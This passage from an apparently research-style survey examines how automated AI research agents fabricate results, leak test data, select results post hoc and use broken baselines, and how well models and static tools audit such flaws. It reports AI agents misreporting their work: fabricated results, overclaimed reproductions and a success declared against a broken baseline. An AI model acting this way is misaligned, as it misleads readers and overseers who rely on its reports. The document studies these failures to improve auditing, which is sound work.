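Chen and colleagues' count of eight comes from language-model judges that could read the code and logs. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, found fewer cases. One reviewer noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should score about 0.5, and suspected that the number was made up.

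Chen and colleagues also ran The AI Scientist v2 on the same ten tasks and compared it with their own system, which uses Claude Code for experiments. They looked for faked results and for methods that a generated paper described but its code did not contain. Each problem appeared in more than half the tasks for both systems, and in almost all the papers from The AI Scientist v2. Two language models flagged the problems, and human annotators checked the evidence. The annotators did not search for problems that both models missed, so the true number could be higher.

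The two judge models ranked the systems in opposite orders for soundness. On a scale from 1 to 10, Google's Gemini gave The AI Scientist v2 an average of 5.0 and the other system 2.0, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6. Comparisons that rely on a single language model as judge therefore deserve caution.

In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, The AI Scientist v2 replaced or cut down its data in only a quarter of the leakage runs. The difference in tasks may explain much of this gap. Luo and colleagues provided a dataset and a well-defined problem, whereas Chen and colleagues provided a workshop theme and the system had to come up with an idea, find data and make the experiment work. An agent has more reason to make something up when its idea turns out to be impractical.

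*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six automated research systems, including Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, summaries of eight award-winning papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, which were already old by then. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the remaining 37, and three human experts read each of the ten. The experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations.

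That figure may be too high, because it includes claims that merely went beyond the evidence, and because the experts knew that AI systems had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious. The results for one system, CycleResearcher, suggest that it could also be too low. Experts reported such claims in 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest share of any system. Yet CycleResearcher only writes text and does not run experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers must be invented. The percentages therefore reflect what a reader can notice, and Gaddipati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the experiments behind the manuscripts.

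In comments on experimental design, the experts criticised Agent Laboratory for testing only on synthetic datasets and Tiny Scientist for using datasets that did not suit the task. A paper by AI Researcher still contained the placeholder "[Dataset Name]".

### Baselines that were broken or too simple

None of these studies reports how often baselines were weak. Gaddipati and colleagues asked their experts to consider baseline comparisons, among other things, but did not publish a separate figure for them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives the most detailed example. It describes four attempts to get from an idea to a finished paper with little human help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and assessed the experiments, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three of the four attempts failed.

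A faulty baseline derailed one of the projects, which was about world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will change so that an agent can plan its actions. These models often learn by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The new idea was to compare the reconstructed image with the original using a second network already trained to relate pictures to words. To test whether this helped, the agents needed a working copy of Dreamer, an established world model.

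The instructions mentioned modern machine-learning practices, so Claude Code rewrote Dreamer using a different software library. It passed in zeros instead of the environment's rewards, so the part of Dreamer that estimates how good a situation is had nothing to learn from. The plan also wrongly called for training on fixed recordings of random actions, although Dreamer has to collect new experience as it learns.

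The resulting baseline scored 95% below published results, but the agents tested their hypothesis anyway. In a report from the experiment stage, the new method was declared a success because it matched the baseline, even though the baseline had learned almost nothing.

The agent that assessed the finished experiment rated the implementation as unfaithful to the plan and concluded that the comparison was invalid. It detected a flaw that another part of the system had introduced and overlooked, but only after the experiment was over. The project ended without anyone correcting the flaw.

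In a second world-model project, the baseline worked but the test was too easy. The agents compared their method with the baseline on FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses ice while avoiding holes. Both methods avoided the holes almost every time, so the comparison could not show whether one was better. The agents also ran it with only one random seed. Claude Code had already replaced the proposed method with a simpler one because training took too long.

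The successful attempt led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper tested whether jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety rules, can be recognised from how much the meaning of the model's answers varies. The human reviewer noted that most of the comparisons were with simple baselines and stronger defences had not been tested. One of the three AI reviewers called the baselines appropriate but wanted another kind of detector in the comparison. A second found no significant weaknesses.

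The simple baselines did little harm here because the paper's conclusion was that the method does not work, and the method lost even to those baselines. A stronger baseline would only have made the failure clearer. Simple baselines are more misleading when the new method beats them.

Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four projects cannot show how common these problems are. They also chose the fourth idea because it looked the easiest to finish.

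### Can agents build a fair baseline?

A fair baseline often requires a faithful copy of somebody else's method, and there are better data on whether agents can produce one. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one specified result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. For 33 of the papers, the authors had not released code, so the agents had to rebuild the method from its description. They matched the published result in 13 of 132 attempts at these papers.

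The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This can lead to faulty copies like the one of Dreamer. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the procedure faithfully but still fell short of the published result. Some of these shortfalls may be due to hardware or chance, but the copy would be a weak baseline whatever the reason.

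These failure rates are not a direct measure of how often baselines are weak. An agent can quote the published score instead of rebuilding the method, and some failed attempts produced no usable number. Agents also do better when they can run the original program. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of the 34 results for which the authors had released the code, data and trained model.

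An agent that knew its reproduction was poor could at least warn readers. Salunkhe and colleagues compared the agents' own verdicts with those of a separate language model that audited the logs and outputs. The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the audit confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the audit confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underrated its work, claiming 19 successful reproductions when the audit confirmed 27.

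### Older systems and missing human comparisons

Most of these figures describe systems that newer ones have surpassed. Salunkhe and colleagues used models from 2026, but left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. Their results suggest that some errors become rarer as agents improve. The two strongest agents were less likely than the two weakest to leave a rebuilt method unchecked, but no less likely to run their measurements on the wrong released file, such as a different trained model from the one in the paper. Post-hoc selection may also persist in newer systems if designers keep passing test scores to the selection step.

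The percentages also measure different things. Luo and colleagues counted runs on an artificial task, while Gaddipati and colleagues counted reviews of ten papers that had already passed a filter. The samples are often tiny. For example, a rate of 80% based on eight out of ten tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

None of the five studies gave the same tasks to human researchers. The 40 runs without leakage are hard to compare with the papers on language models and security, more than a quarter of which had clear leakage, because those papers used real data, where leakage can happen in many more ways. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. This is far better than 13 out of 132, but the papers and the standard of success were different. A fair comparison would give people and agents the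 same untidy dataset, let each choose their own split and baselines, and check the code of both in the same way.

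## Can a model recognise a flawed experiment from its description?

An automated researcher could catch some of these errors by checking its plan before running anything. The best language models of 2026 usually recognise a flawed design when they see it next to a sound version of the same experiment. When they choose the flawed design instead, they have often noticed the flaw and dismissed it. They do much worse when they see a design alone, which is how an agent would see its own plan.

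Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested this with 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. In each pair, one proposal describes an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is a copy with a single flaw added. The model has to pick the more methodologically sound proposal.

### Building the pairs

The experiments come from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences selected for talks or special mention between 2024 and 2026. Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, extracted the set-up, data, tuning, measures and controls of an important experiment from each paper. It marked anything the paper left out as unspecified, to avoid inventing details. A further step turned this information into proposals with a median length of about 1,050 words.

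Opus 4.6 then planned a flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text, or about 21 words, and every edit changed less than 10%.

An edit of this size can easily introduce a weak baseline. Suppose a proposal compares a new two-stage method with an ordinary network. An edit could add that, for fairness, the ordinary network will have no more adjustable parameters than the method's second stage. This sounds careful, but it leaves the baseline far too small to compete, because the first stage also has parameters and contributes much to the result.

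Language models also checked the pairs and rejected one if the edit matched another experiment in the same paper, if it made no difference to what a researcher would run, if nobody could spot the flaw without the paper, or if the wording gave it away. Finally, Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved, so the remaining flaws are harder to spot than a random selection would be.

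The original experiment does not have to be perfect. The answer key is correct as long as the edit made the experiment worse, which is much easier to establish than whether a published experiment is sound in every respect.

### Why a model has to choose correctly twice

The order in which language models read two options often influences their choice. Ebadian and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the original both times. Random guessing gets credit on 25% of pairs. A model that always chooses the first design gets none, although half its answers are correct.

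Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, declined to answer in at least one order for 7.8% of pairs. It scored 79.6% on the remaining pairs, or 73.5% overall if refusals count as errors.

Ebadian and colleagues also report per-order accuracy, the share of single answers that were correct. The difference between the two measures reveals how often the order decided the answer:

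share of pairs right in only one order = 2 × (per-order accuracy − both-orders accuracy)

Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately. It was right in both orders for 43% of pairs, was right in only one order for 47% (871 of 1,858), and chose the flawed design both times for about 10%. Opus 5 was far more consistent, but it also answered correctly in one order on most of the pairs it failed.

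When a model chooses the original design in one order but the flawed one in the other, its correct answer might be luck, since a model that favours the first design will be right whenever the original comes first. Ebadian and colleagues took 8,781 of these correct answers from 19 models and had another model compare the reasoning with a description of the flaw. In 85.5% of the answers, the models identified the altered detail and correctly explained why it was a problem. In another 14.4%, they criticised the right detail for a different reason. They missed the flaw entirely in only eight answers.

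The models answered correctly more often when the original design came before the flawed one. When the original came second, several models also reasoned at greater length and reported less confidence, even on pairs they got right in both orders. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how the model judges the original.

### Judging one design at a time

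An agent that checks its own plan usually has no corrected copy to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues came closer to this situation by showing models one proposal at a time and asking for a score from 0 to 100. Each model scored each proposal three times and got full credit if the original had the higher average, or half credit for a tie.

Opus 5 again scored highest, at 68.8%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Chance is 50% here, so the comparable figure for Opus 5 is its per-order accuracy of around 87%, not its 77.9%. Every model lost between 4 and 19 percentage points when it saw the designs separately. Whether a model solved a pair in one format was only weakly correlated with whether it solved the same pair in the other (0.17 to 0.26), so recognising a flaw in a comparison is a weak predictor of whether the model will penalise that flaw in isolation.

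Even 68.8% probably overstates how useful models would be in practice, because the accuracy figure depends only on which proposal scored higher. A model that gives the original 86 points and the flawed copy 84 gets full credit, although it has rated both as sound and would presumably let both experiments go ahead. To stop a bad experiment, a model has to give the flawed design a low score. The instructions reserved scores below 10 for designs with fatal faults such as data leakage, but the accuracy figure does not reflect whether models followed that rule.

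Models do even worse when no single flaw separates the proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preferences about 77% of the time. The test is a weaker measure of error detection than Tampered ML, because preferences also depend on how important a question seems, and the researchers themselves agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering.

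### How many of the flaws are leakage or weak baselines?

Ebadian and colleagues sorted the flaws into eight types. The most common, at 20.5%, is a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the method under test. They classify most weak baselines as unfair comparisons, where one method gets more tuning, more information or a more favourable scoring rule. Choosing an unsuitable baseline for the claim counts as a measurement mismatch. Data leakage accounts for 2.8% of the pairs, or about 52.

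Stronger models did better than weaker ones on every type of flaw, but the ranking among the best was less clear. There were only 52 leakage pairs, so a score of 78% on them would have a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 87%.

Leakage may be rare in the test because it is well known. Many models would recognise a proposal that openly tunes its settings on the test set, and the filter removed pairs that the panel found easy. If so, the remaining leakage pairs would be unusually subtle. The overall score of 77.9% is better evidence about judging experimental design in general than about detecting leakage.

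### Noticing a flaw and choosing the flawed design anyway

Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind models' wrong choices and found that the models often named the relevant problem but gave it too little weight. In one case, a model wrote that the altered design introduced "a minor supervision leak" but still preferred it because the leak was "explicitly disclosed", while the original left the procedure unspecified. Disclosing a leak helps readers discount the result but does not make the score accurate.

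Models also mistook detail for rigour. A proposal that specifies exactly how it will do something wrong can look more careful than one that leaves the step open. Common practice also misled them. One model counted it as a strength that a flawed design followed normal practice in the field, but common practice can be wrong, as the LIBSVM user guide's advice on scaling showed.

Some models repeated the flawed proposal's own justification. In the earlier example of the undersized network, this would mean accepting the proposal's claim that the limit on parameters makes the comparison fair, without checking it. Others applied a sound principle in the wrong direction, or criticised both designs without working out which objection threatened the conclusion.

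One model contradicted itself when the order of the two designs changed. The altered design excluded certain failures from a win rate. The model called this exclusion a red flag when the original design came first, but praised it as the right way to isolate the effect under study when the original came second.

Models also made errors when they claimed to recall what the original paper did, got it wrong, and chose the flawed design because it matched the false memory. An accurate memory would raise a model's score without any methodological judgement. This may also have happened, since almost nine in ten of the papers come from 2024 or 2025 conferences and some were probably in the models' training data.

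This analysis is qualitative, so it does not establish which mistake is most common. But several of the mistakes would matter for an automated researcher, because a plan written by a language model is likely to be detailed, follow common practice and justify each choice. The same features made flawed designs persuasive in the test.

### What happens when the model knows there is a flaw?

If models recognise a problem but underrate it, a hint should help. Ebadian and colleagues tried several hints on 896 pairs of designs that at least one of three strong models had failed on. In one version, they told the model that one design contained a deliberate flaw and asked it to find which one. In another, they also named the type of flaw.

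Telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that a flaw existed improved their accuracy, and telling them its type brought the largest further gain. A third version supplied three critical reviews of each proposal, with the objections sorted by severity, but did not hint that anyone had altered a design. The reviews also helped, especially Opus 4.7, which did best of all with the reviews and both hints. Gemini gained nothing more from the reviews once told the type of flaw.

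These gains suggest that models make many of the errors because they don't apply knowledge they already have. For example, Opus 4.6 planned and wrote the flaws in the test, but when it compared the designs without being told about the flaws, it chose the original in both orders only 43% of the time. If Opus 4.6 was on the panel, the difficulty filter may have lowered that figure.

Part of the improvement on the hard pairs may be due to chance. Ebadian and colleagues chose these pairs because models had failed them, usually on a single attempt in each order. Some of those failures were bad luck and would disappear on a second attempt even without a hint. Chance does not explain why naming the type of flaw helped more than saying only that there was a flaw.

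In practice, nobody can tell an agent which flaw its plan contains, but a checklist could ask it to look for leakage, then for an unfair baseline, and so on. The benefit of a checklist depends on how often it makes a model reject a good design. The test with hints did not measure this, because one of the two designs was always flawed, so a model that finds fault with everything was not penalised.

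Every model also improved when it was allowed to reason at greater length before answering, though with diminishing returns. The extra reasoning did not make up for a weaker model, since Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

### How reliable is the answer key?

A model's choice counts as wrong only because other models judged the edit to be harmful. Ebadian and colleagues had 92 reviewers with graduate-level training in machine learning check those judgments. One reviewer examined each of the 210 pairs, first choosing the better design without knowing which was the original. The reviewer then saw the flaw and decided whether it was real and serious.

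The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs in the test are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). Of the pairs that all three strong models had failed, reviewers judged only 66% valid. They rejected most of the others because the altered design seemed a reasonable alternative, or because they couldn't say it was clearly worse.

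Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore defensible choices, and a perfect judge would not score 100%. If 14% of the pairs are invalid and such a judge agreed with the answer key on a quarter of them, its score would be

0.86 + 0.14 × 0.25 ≈ 90%

Measured against that ceiling, Opus 5's shortfall is about 12 points instead of 22.

Before they saw the answer, the reviewers chose the original in 59% of cases and the flawed design in 35%, and were unsure in the rest. These figures are not comparable with the models' results, because the reviewers had mostly difficult pairs, could answer "unclear", and saw the differences highlighted. Their first choice was also mainly meant to make them read both designs carefully. It is therefore unknown whether Opus 5 does this task better or worse than a competent researcher, although the task was evidently not easy for people.

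The results also call for some caution because several of the study's authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models built the pairs and performed best. Ebadian and colleagues also tested models only on flaws in other researchers' experiments, not on whether they judge their own designs equally well.

### Finding errors in whole papers

A full paper is harder to check than a short proposal, because the error could be anywhere and there is no sound version to compare it with. Detection rates are lowest for real errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built SPOT, a collection of 83 papers from ten scientific fields containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

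Son and colleagues treated their list of errors as complete, so some of those other reports may have been correct, but they checked some of the models' reports with experts and concluded that this was very unlikely. The results were also inconsistent. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 37.8% of the errors overall, including 62.6% of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

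Only two of the 91 errors in SPOT concern the set-up of an experiment, while 64 involve equations, proofs or duplicated figures. Son and colleagues also left out errors that a reader could detect only with outside material such as code or a dataset, which excludes much of the data leakage in published research.

Planted errors are easier to count because the researcher knows where they are. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors into recent machine-learning papers, each undermining a central claim. The models under test could mark up to ten passages per paper. OpenAI's GPT 5 included the faulty passage among its ten in 39.1% of cases and among its top three in 19.2%. The other four models scored between 19.8% and 35.2% with ten passages.

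These rates depend on how hard Xi and colleagues made the errors to find. They first discarded errors that looked too easy. They then gave each paper to a fresh copy of the model that had written its error, told it that the paper contained an error, and discarded the error if the copy found it. This second step removed about half of the remaining errors. GPT 5's 39.1% is therefore its success rate after the errors that models had already caught were removed. Human checkers judged 90% of the remaining errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% of those written by GPT 5 to be valid.

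Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PaperAudit-Bench*, likewise planted errors in machine-learning papers, aiming to make automated peer review more critical. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), another benchmark of this type, gives a practical reason for planting errors: a model with internet access might be able to look up a published correction or retraction, but it cannot look up a newly invented error.

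The most recent detection rates for planted errors are much higher. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100. The weakest system, a commercial review tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because they missed different errors. Litvak also cites *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, a study covering eight fields, where the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors.

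GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. A reviewer who objects to nearly everything will find most of the planted errors. Human reviewers of medical papers found only about three in ten planted errors, but the errors were different and the reviewers wrote far fewer comments, so the comparison is loose. Litvak also didn't verify all 100 errors by hand.

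### Asking for a review or asking for errors

Models may overlook an error because they are doing another task. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) studied systems that write complete peer reviews. They edited nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing so that the evidence no longer supported the conclusions. In one paper, they changed the claim that a method beat certain rivals to a claim that it beat all existing models. In another, they changed a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. For comparison, they also made harmless edits, such as switching to British spelling.

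If the systems had recognised the faulty reasoning, their reviews should have become more critical, paid more attention to soundness and given lower scores. Dycke and Gurevych found no significant effect. The systems may still have noticed some flaws, since one extra objection can easily get lost in an average over whole reviews, which also cover novelty, clarity and other matters. But an author or editor who relied on the score would have received no warning.

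An older study by Liu and Shah, which Xi and colleagues describe, also found that the wording of the task matters. GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, and better when asked specifically for errors. The hints in Tampered ML had a similar effect on models from 2026, so newer models still have this weakness. This matters for automated researchers that ask a language model to review a finished paper and rely on its overall verdict.

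### Why the detection rates differ

The tests ask for different things, and their percentages do not belong on a single scale.

| Test | What the model reads | What earns credit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ebadian and colleagues, pairs | A sound proposal and a flawed copy | Choosing the sound one in both orders | 77.9%, Opus 5 (chance 25%) |
| Ebadian and colleagues, single proposals | One proposal at a time | Giving the sound one a higher score | 68.8%, Opus 5 (chance 50%) |
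| Litvak | A paper with ten planted errors | Reporting a planted error | 71%, GPT-5.5 |
| Xi and colleagues | A paper with one planted error | Marking the faulty passage in ten tries | 39.1%, GPT 5 |
| Son and colleagues | A paper with errors its authors admitted | Reporting an admitted error | 21.1%, o3 |

Finding a flaw in a whole paper is harder than choosing the better of two versions of a text, because the model can't use the difference between versions to locate the flaw. Real errors are harder still to find, partly because the authors and often the reviewers have already missed them. They also include duplicated images and errors in specialised mathematics, which have little to do with judging an experiment.

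Researchers who plant errors largely decide how hard the test will be. Models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, and he revised it several times. Ebadian and colleagues removed flaws that models had already found, as did Xi and colleagues. A score of 40% or 70% therefore depends on which errors the researchers chose as well as on the model's ability. It is not an estimate of how many flaws the model would catch in ordinary research, where nobody knows how common each kind of flaw is.

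SPOT and FLAWS also tested models from 2025 that have since been superseded, so their results of 21.1% and 39.1% are poor guides to what current models can do. On the same Tampered ML pairs, Opus 5 scored 35 points higher than Opus 4.6. Progress is less even on Litvak's papers, where GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 but Opus 4.8 found fewer errors (52) than the older Opus 4.6 (59). Dycke and Gurevych's finding is also from 2025, but high scores on paired designs don't overturn it, because choosing between two designs is a different task from writing a review.

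Newer models still have trouble with missing information. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. He had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions from one paper, and no system asked whether the authors had left out any results. Leakage and weak baselines also often show up in a paper only as missing details, such as the order of two steps or how much the baseline was tuned. The text then contains no false statement to find, so a careful reader can only ask for the missing detail.

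## Do code, data and logs make flaws easier to find?

An auditor with an experiment's code and logs can check details that the paper omits, such as whether feature selection came before or after the data was split. Language models find leakage much more often with this material, though they also raise many false alarms. Short programs that trace or test the data detect some kinds of leakage more reliably than language models do, but they can't detect others. Weak baselines are harder to find because the files may not include the method that should have been compared.

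### The same audit with and without the code

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to code and logs helps in finding flaws. For each of the four faults they had studied in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, judged whether each project had the fault. In one condition it read only the finished paper, and in the other it also had the generated code and the trace log, which records what the system did, including discarded runs.

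| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With code and logs: caught | With code and logs: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Flattering measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |

The auditor was right in 51.4% of its judgments when it had only the paper, which is close to chance, and in 74.0% when it also had the code and logs. The gain was largest for leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a study of how AI research and peer review influence each other, cites overall figures of 53.7% and 81.5%, apparently from a revised version of the experiment.

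The leakage cases were easier to detect than most real ones. Luo and colleagues had to plant many of the leaks by hand, and they used one of the crudest forms of leakage. They edited the code so that the training set included the test set, and changed the logs to match. Because the evidence was in the code and logs, an auditor with only the paper had little chance of finding these leaks.

A paper can reveal data leakage if it describes the procedure in enough detail. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several language models assessed a published study on recognising gestures for drone rescue and agreed that its evaluation did not support claims about people absent from the training data. But the models assessed only this one flawed study, so the result does not show how often they would raise the same objection to a sound study.

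Luo and colleagues also told the auditor what to look for. For leakage, they told it to check whether the program used test data in training, feature extraction or tuning, whether the program used the test set only once, and whether the splits were clear. The printed instructions for post-hoc selection end with a question about data leakage, apparently a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, its 70.0% accuracy on post-hoc selection may understate how well it can detect that flaw.

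A list of rules helps only with faults that someone thought to include. *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026) describes AI reviewers that found a program that broke a written rule. The rule had existed for weeks but had no effect until the reviewers checked the code against it. Written rules covered only six of the nine defects recorded during that project.

Logs are also less useful if the relevant number is hard to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents a research system with structured records, tested AI auditors on logs from several systems. In one report, a dataset's coverage in one band of light was given as 58.7%, when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in a separate file that the relevant summary pointed to.

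### How many alarms are right?

Half the projects in Luo and colleagues' leakage test had leaks, so about 79% of the auditor's alarms were right. In practice leaks may be rarer, and then false alarms make up a larger share. Suppose that one experiment in ten leaks and the auditor performs as it did in the test. The share of alarms that are right is

(0.10 × 0.83) / (0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.22) ≈ 30%

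Out of 1,000 experiments, 100 contain a leak, and the auditor catches 83 of them. It also flags 198 of the 900 sound experiments, so fewer than one in three of its 281 alarms are correct.

A pass is more informative than an alarm. The auditor passes 719 experiments, of which 17 leak, so the chance of a leak falls from 10% to 2.4% after a pass. The audit is therefore useful for deciding which experiments to examine first, but an alarm alone does not justify discarding a result. These figures assume that the auditor would catch real leaks as often as planted ones, which is optimistic.

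False alarms remain a problem with newer models. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on programs that another model had written for scientific problems. Tests written by scientists determined which programs were correct, and the faulty ones had errors of all kinds. Reading each program once, the model flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. If one program in ten were faulty, about 26% of the programs it flagged would contain errors.

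When the auditor read each program eight times and any single alarm counted, these rates rose to 72.8% and 36.0%. At the same base rate, only about 18% of its alarms would be right. The wording of the task mattered even more. When the instructions opened with the whole research problem instead of the one step the program had to solve, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because they did not solve the whole problem.

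Dong also cites a study by Chelate and Heuer in which language models found planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time but flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If one script in ten were flawed, only 18% to 40% of the scripts the models flagged would actually have a flaw, even if they caught every flawed script.

Some apparent false alarms are correct. In another of Dong's experiments, the model flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean results, and 8 of these flags identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. A measured false-alarm rate can therefore be too high if the evaluator has not checked the clean cases carefully. Models rather than people made all the ratings in this work, so the ratings also need confirmation.

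### Tracing data through the code

A program can check the order of steps without running the experiment, a method known as static analysis. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a detector for notebooks, documents that mix code with its results and are popular in data science. It works roughly as follows:

1. Sort the operations on data into those that handle each row separately and those that combine rows. Replacing blanks with zero handles each row separately, while computing a column's average or selecting features combines rows.
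2. Follow each dataset through the code to find out which datasets contain the same rows.
3. Find the commands that train a model and those that evaluate it, which shows which data served each purpose.
4. Raise an alarm if training and test data share rows, if an operation combined rows from both before training, or if the code evaluates models repeatedly on the same data and has no separate test set.

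In the textbook example with 5,000 random features, the detector would trace the data from all 50 cases through feature selection to the classifier. Feature selection combines rows, including those later used for testing, so step 4 would raise an alarm.

Yang and colleagues compared the detector with human labels on 100 random notebooks. It could process 94 of them and checked each for three kinds of leakage, which made 282 possible findings. It raised 41 alarms, of which 40 were correct. It missed 19 of the 59 real leaks, often because the code used a library it did not cover.

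The detector's 92.9% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because one that never raised an alarm would score 79%. Its low false alarm rate is more impressive, with only one of 223 sound cases wrongly flagged. If one case in ten leaked, about 94% of its alarms would be right. A rate based on one false alarm is uncertain, but even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (2.5%), three quarters of the alarms would be right. Luo and colleagues' auditor caught 83% of leaks, compared with 68% for this detector, but the two tests used different kinds of leakage.

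People also find such leaks hard to spot, even when they have the code. One member of Yang's team first labelled the 100 notebooks, and the labels on 7 were corrected after a second opinion. In a much larger collection, the operation that leaked information was on average 293 lines away from where the model used the data.

The detector reported leakage in 29.6% of more than 107,000 public notebooks, and in 16.2% of the tutorials among them. These figures don't measure how many results were wrong. When Yang and colleagues corrected some notebooks, the scores often changed little or not at all. Static analysis can detect a leak, but somebody still has to run the corrected experiment to find out how much the leak affected the results.

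The detector also cannot find leaks that depend on what the data mean. The code doesn't show that a column called "medication" stands in for a diagnosis, or that two rows describe the same patient. The detector also has no access to earlier versions of a notebook. A researcher may change one line, rerun the test and repeat this 50 times, and the final file will contain a single evaluation. For an automated researcher, the trace log records the earlier versions and runs.

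Later tools have made the method easier to use, but without new measurements of its accuracy. *LeakageDetector* (2025) added Yang's detector to a popular code editor. Truong, Zhang and colleagues extended it to notebooks and added automatic repairs in *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), but they relied on Yang's accuracy figures and tried the tool on 31 files with three volunteers. When code has used a test set too often, the repair inserts a command to load new test data, which the researcher still has to obtain. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a separate detector by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban whose alarms are correct 93% of the time.

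A language model can look for a wider range of faults than fixed rules cover. In *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), large models wrote 66 questions about common faults, and a small model answers them for each file. On Yang's labelled notebooks, the tool found every case in which preprocessing had leaked information, and 65% of its warnings about such leaks were correct. It found only 18% of the cases with repeated testing and none of those in which training and test data overlapped.

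The small model reported 21 flaws in its most serious category when it checked the code of 38 published papers, and a larger model judged only 5 of them to be real. That category included leakage and a common error in training neural networks. The small model had scored 97.7% on short test files, but this was a poor guide to its performance on real research code. In one question, Samsonau also instructs the model to excuse leaky preprocessing if it is marked as intentional in a code comment, even though it still inflates the score.

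### Testing the data and the model

Some leaks can be found only by examining the data or rerunning the experiment. The simplest check is to look for rows that appear in both the training and test sets. A program can hash each row and count the test rows whose hashes also appear in the training set. This misses different scans of the same patient, which are not identical, but a second search can compare patient numbers. Finding near copies requires a measure of similarity and a threshold.

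This check can reveal copied cases and overlapping splits, but not whether someone selected features on the full dataset. It will miss a repeated patient if the file contains no patient number. It can also raise false alarms, because short rows with few possible values sometimes match by chance.

Language models should run this search as a program instead of reading the table. Dong gave GPT-5.6 Terra tables of 120 rows each. Twenty of the tables contained duplicated rows, and another 20 had shuffled values in the column to be predicted. The model read each of these 40 tables four times and flagged none of them.

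Shuffling the labels tests a whole procedure only if the shuffle comes before every other step. If the program selects the features first and shuffles afterwards, the features no longer match the labels, so the score falls to chance and the leak from feature selection goes undetected. The program should therefore shuffle, repeat everything from feature selection to the final test, and do this many times to find out how much scores vary by luck.

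Yang and colleagues give an example with 200 cases, random labels and 10,000 random features. The program keeps 25 of the features before splitting the data, and it scores 76% instead of about 50%. Their code tests on 50 cases, where a sound procedure would usually score between 36% and 64%, so 76% is clear evidence of a flaw.

The same test can also expose post-hoc selection if the program includes the selection step. Suppose it runs 50 independent variants on shuffled labels and reports the best score on 1,000 test cases. The expected score is about 53.6%, although every variant is guessing. The excess over 50% is small, so the program would have to repeat the test several times to distinguish it from luck.

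Shuffling the labels doesn't expose features that stand in for the answer. Once the labels are random, blood-pressure medication no longer predicts high blood pressure, so the score drops to chance and the procedure passes the test. Duplicates in the original data can also go undetected, because shuffling may give the two copies different labels.

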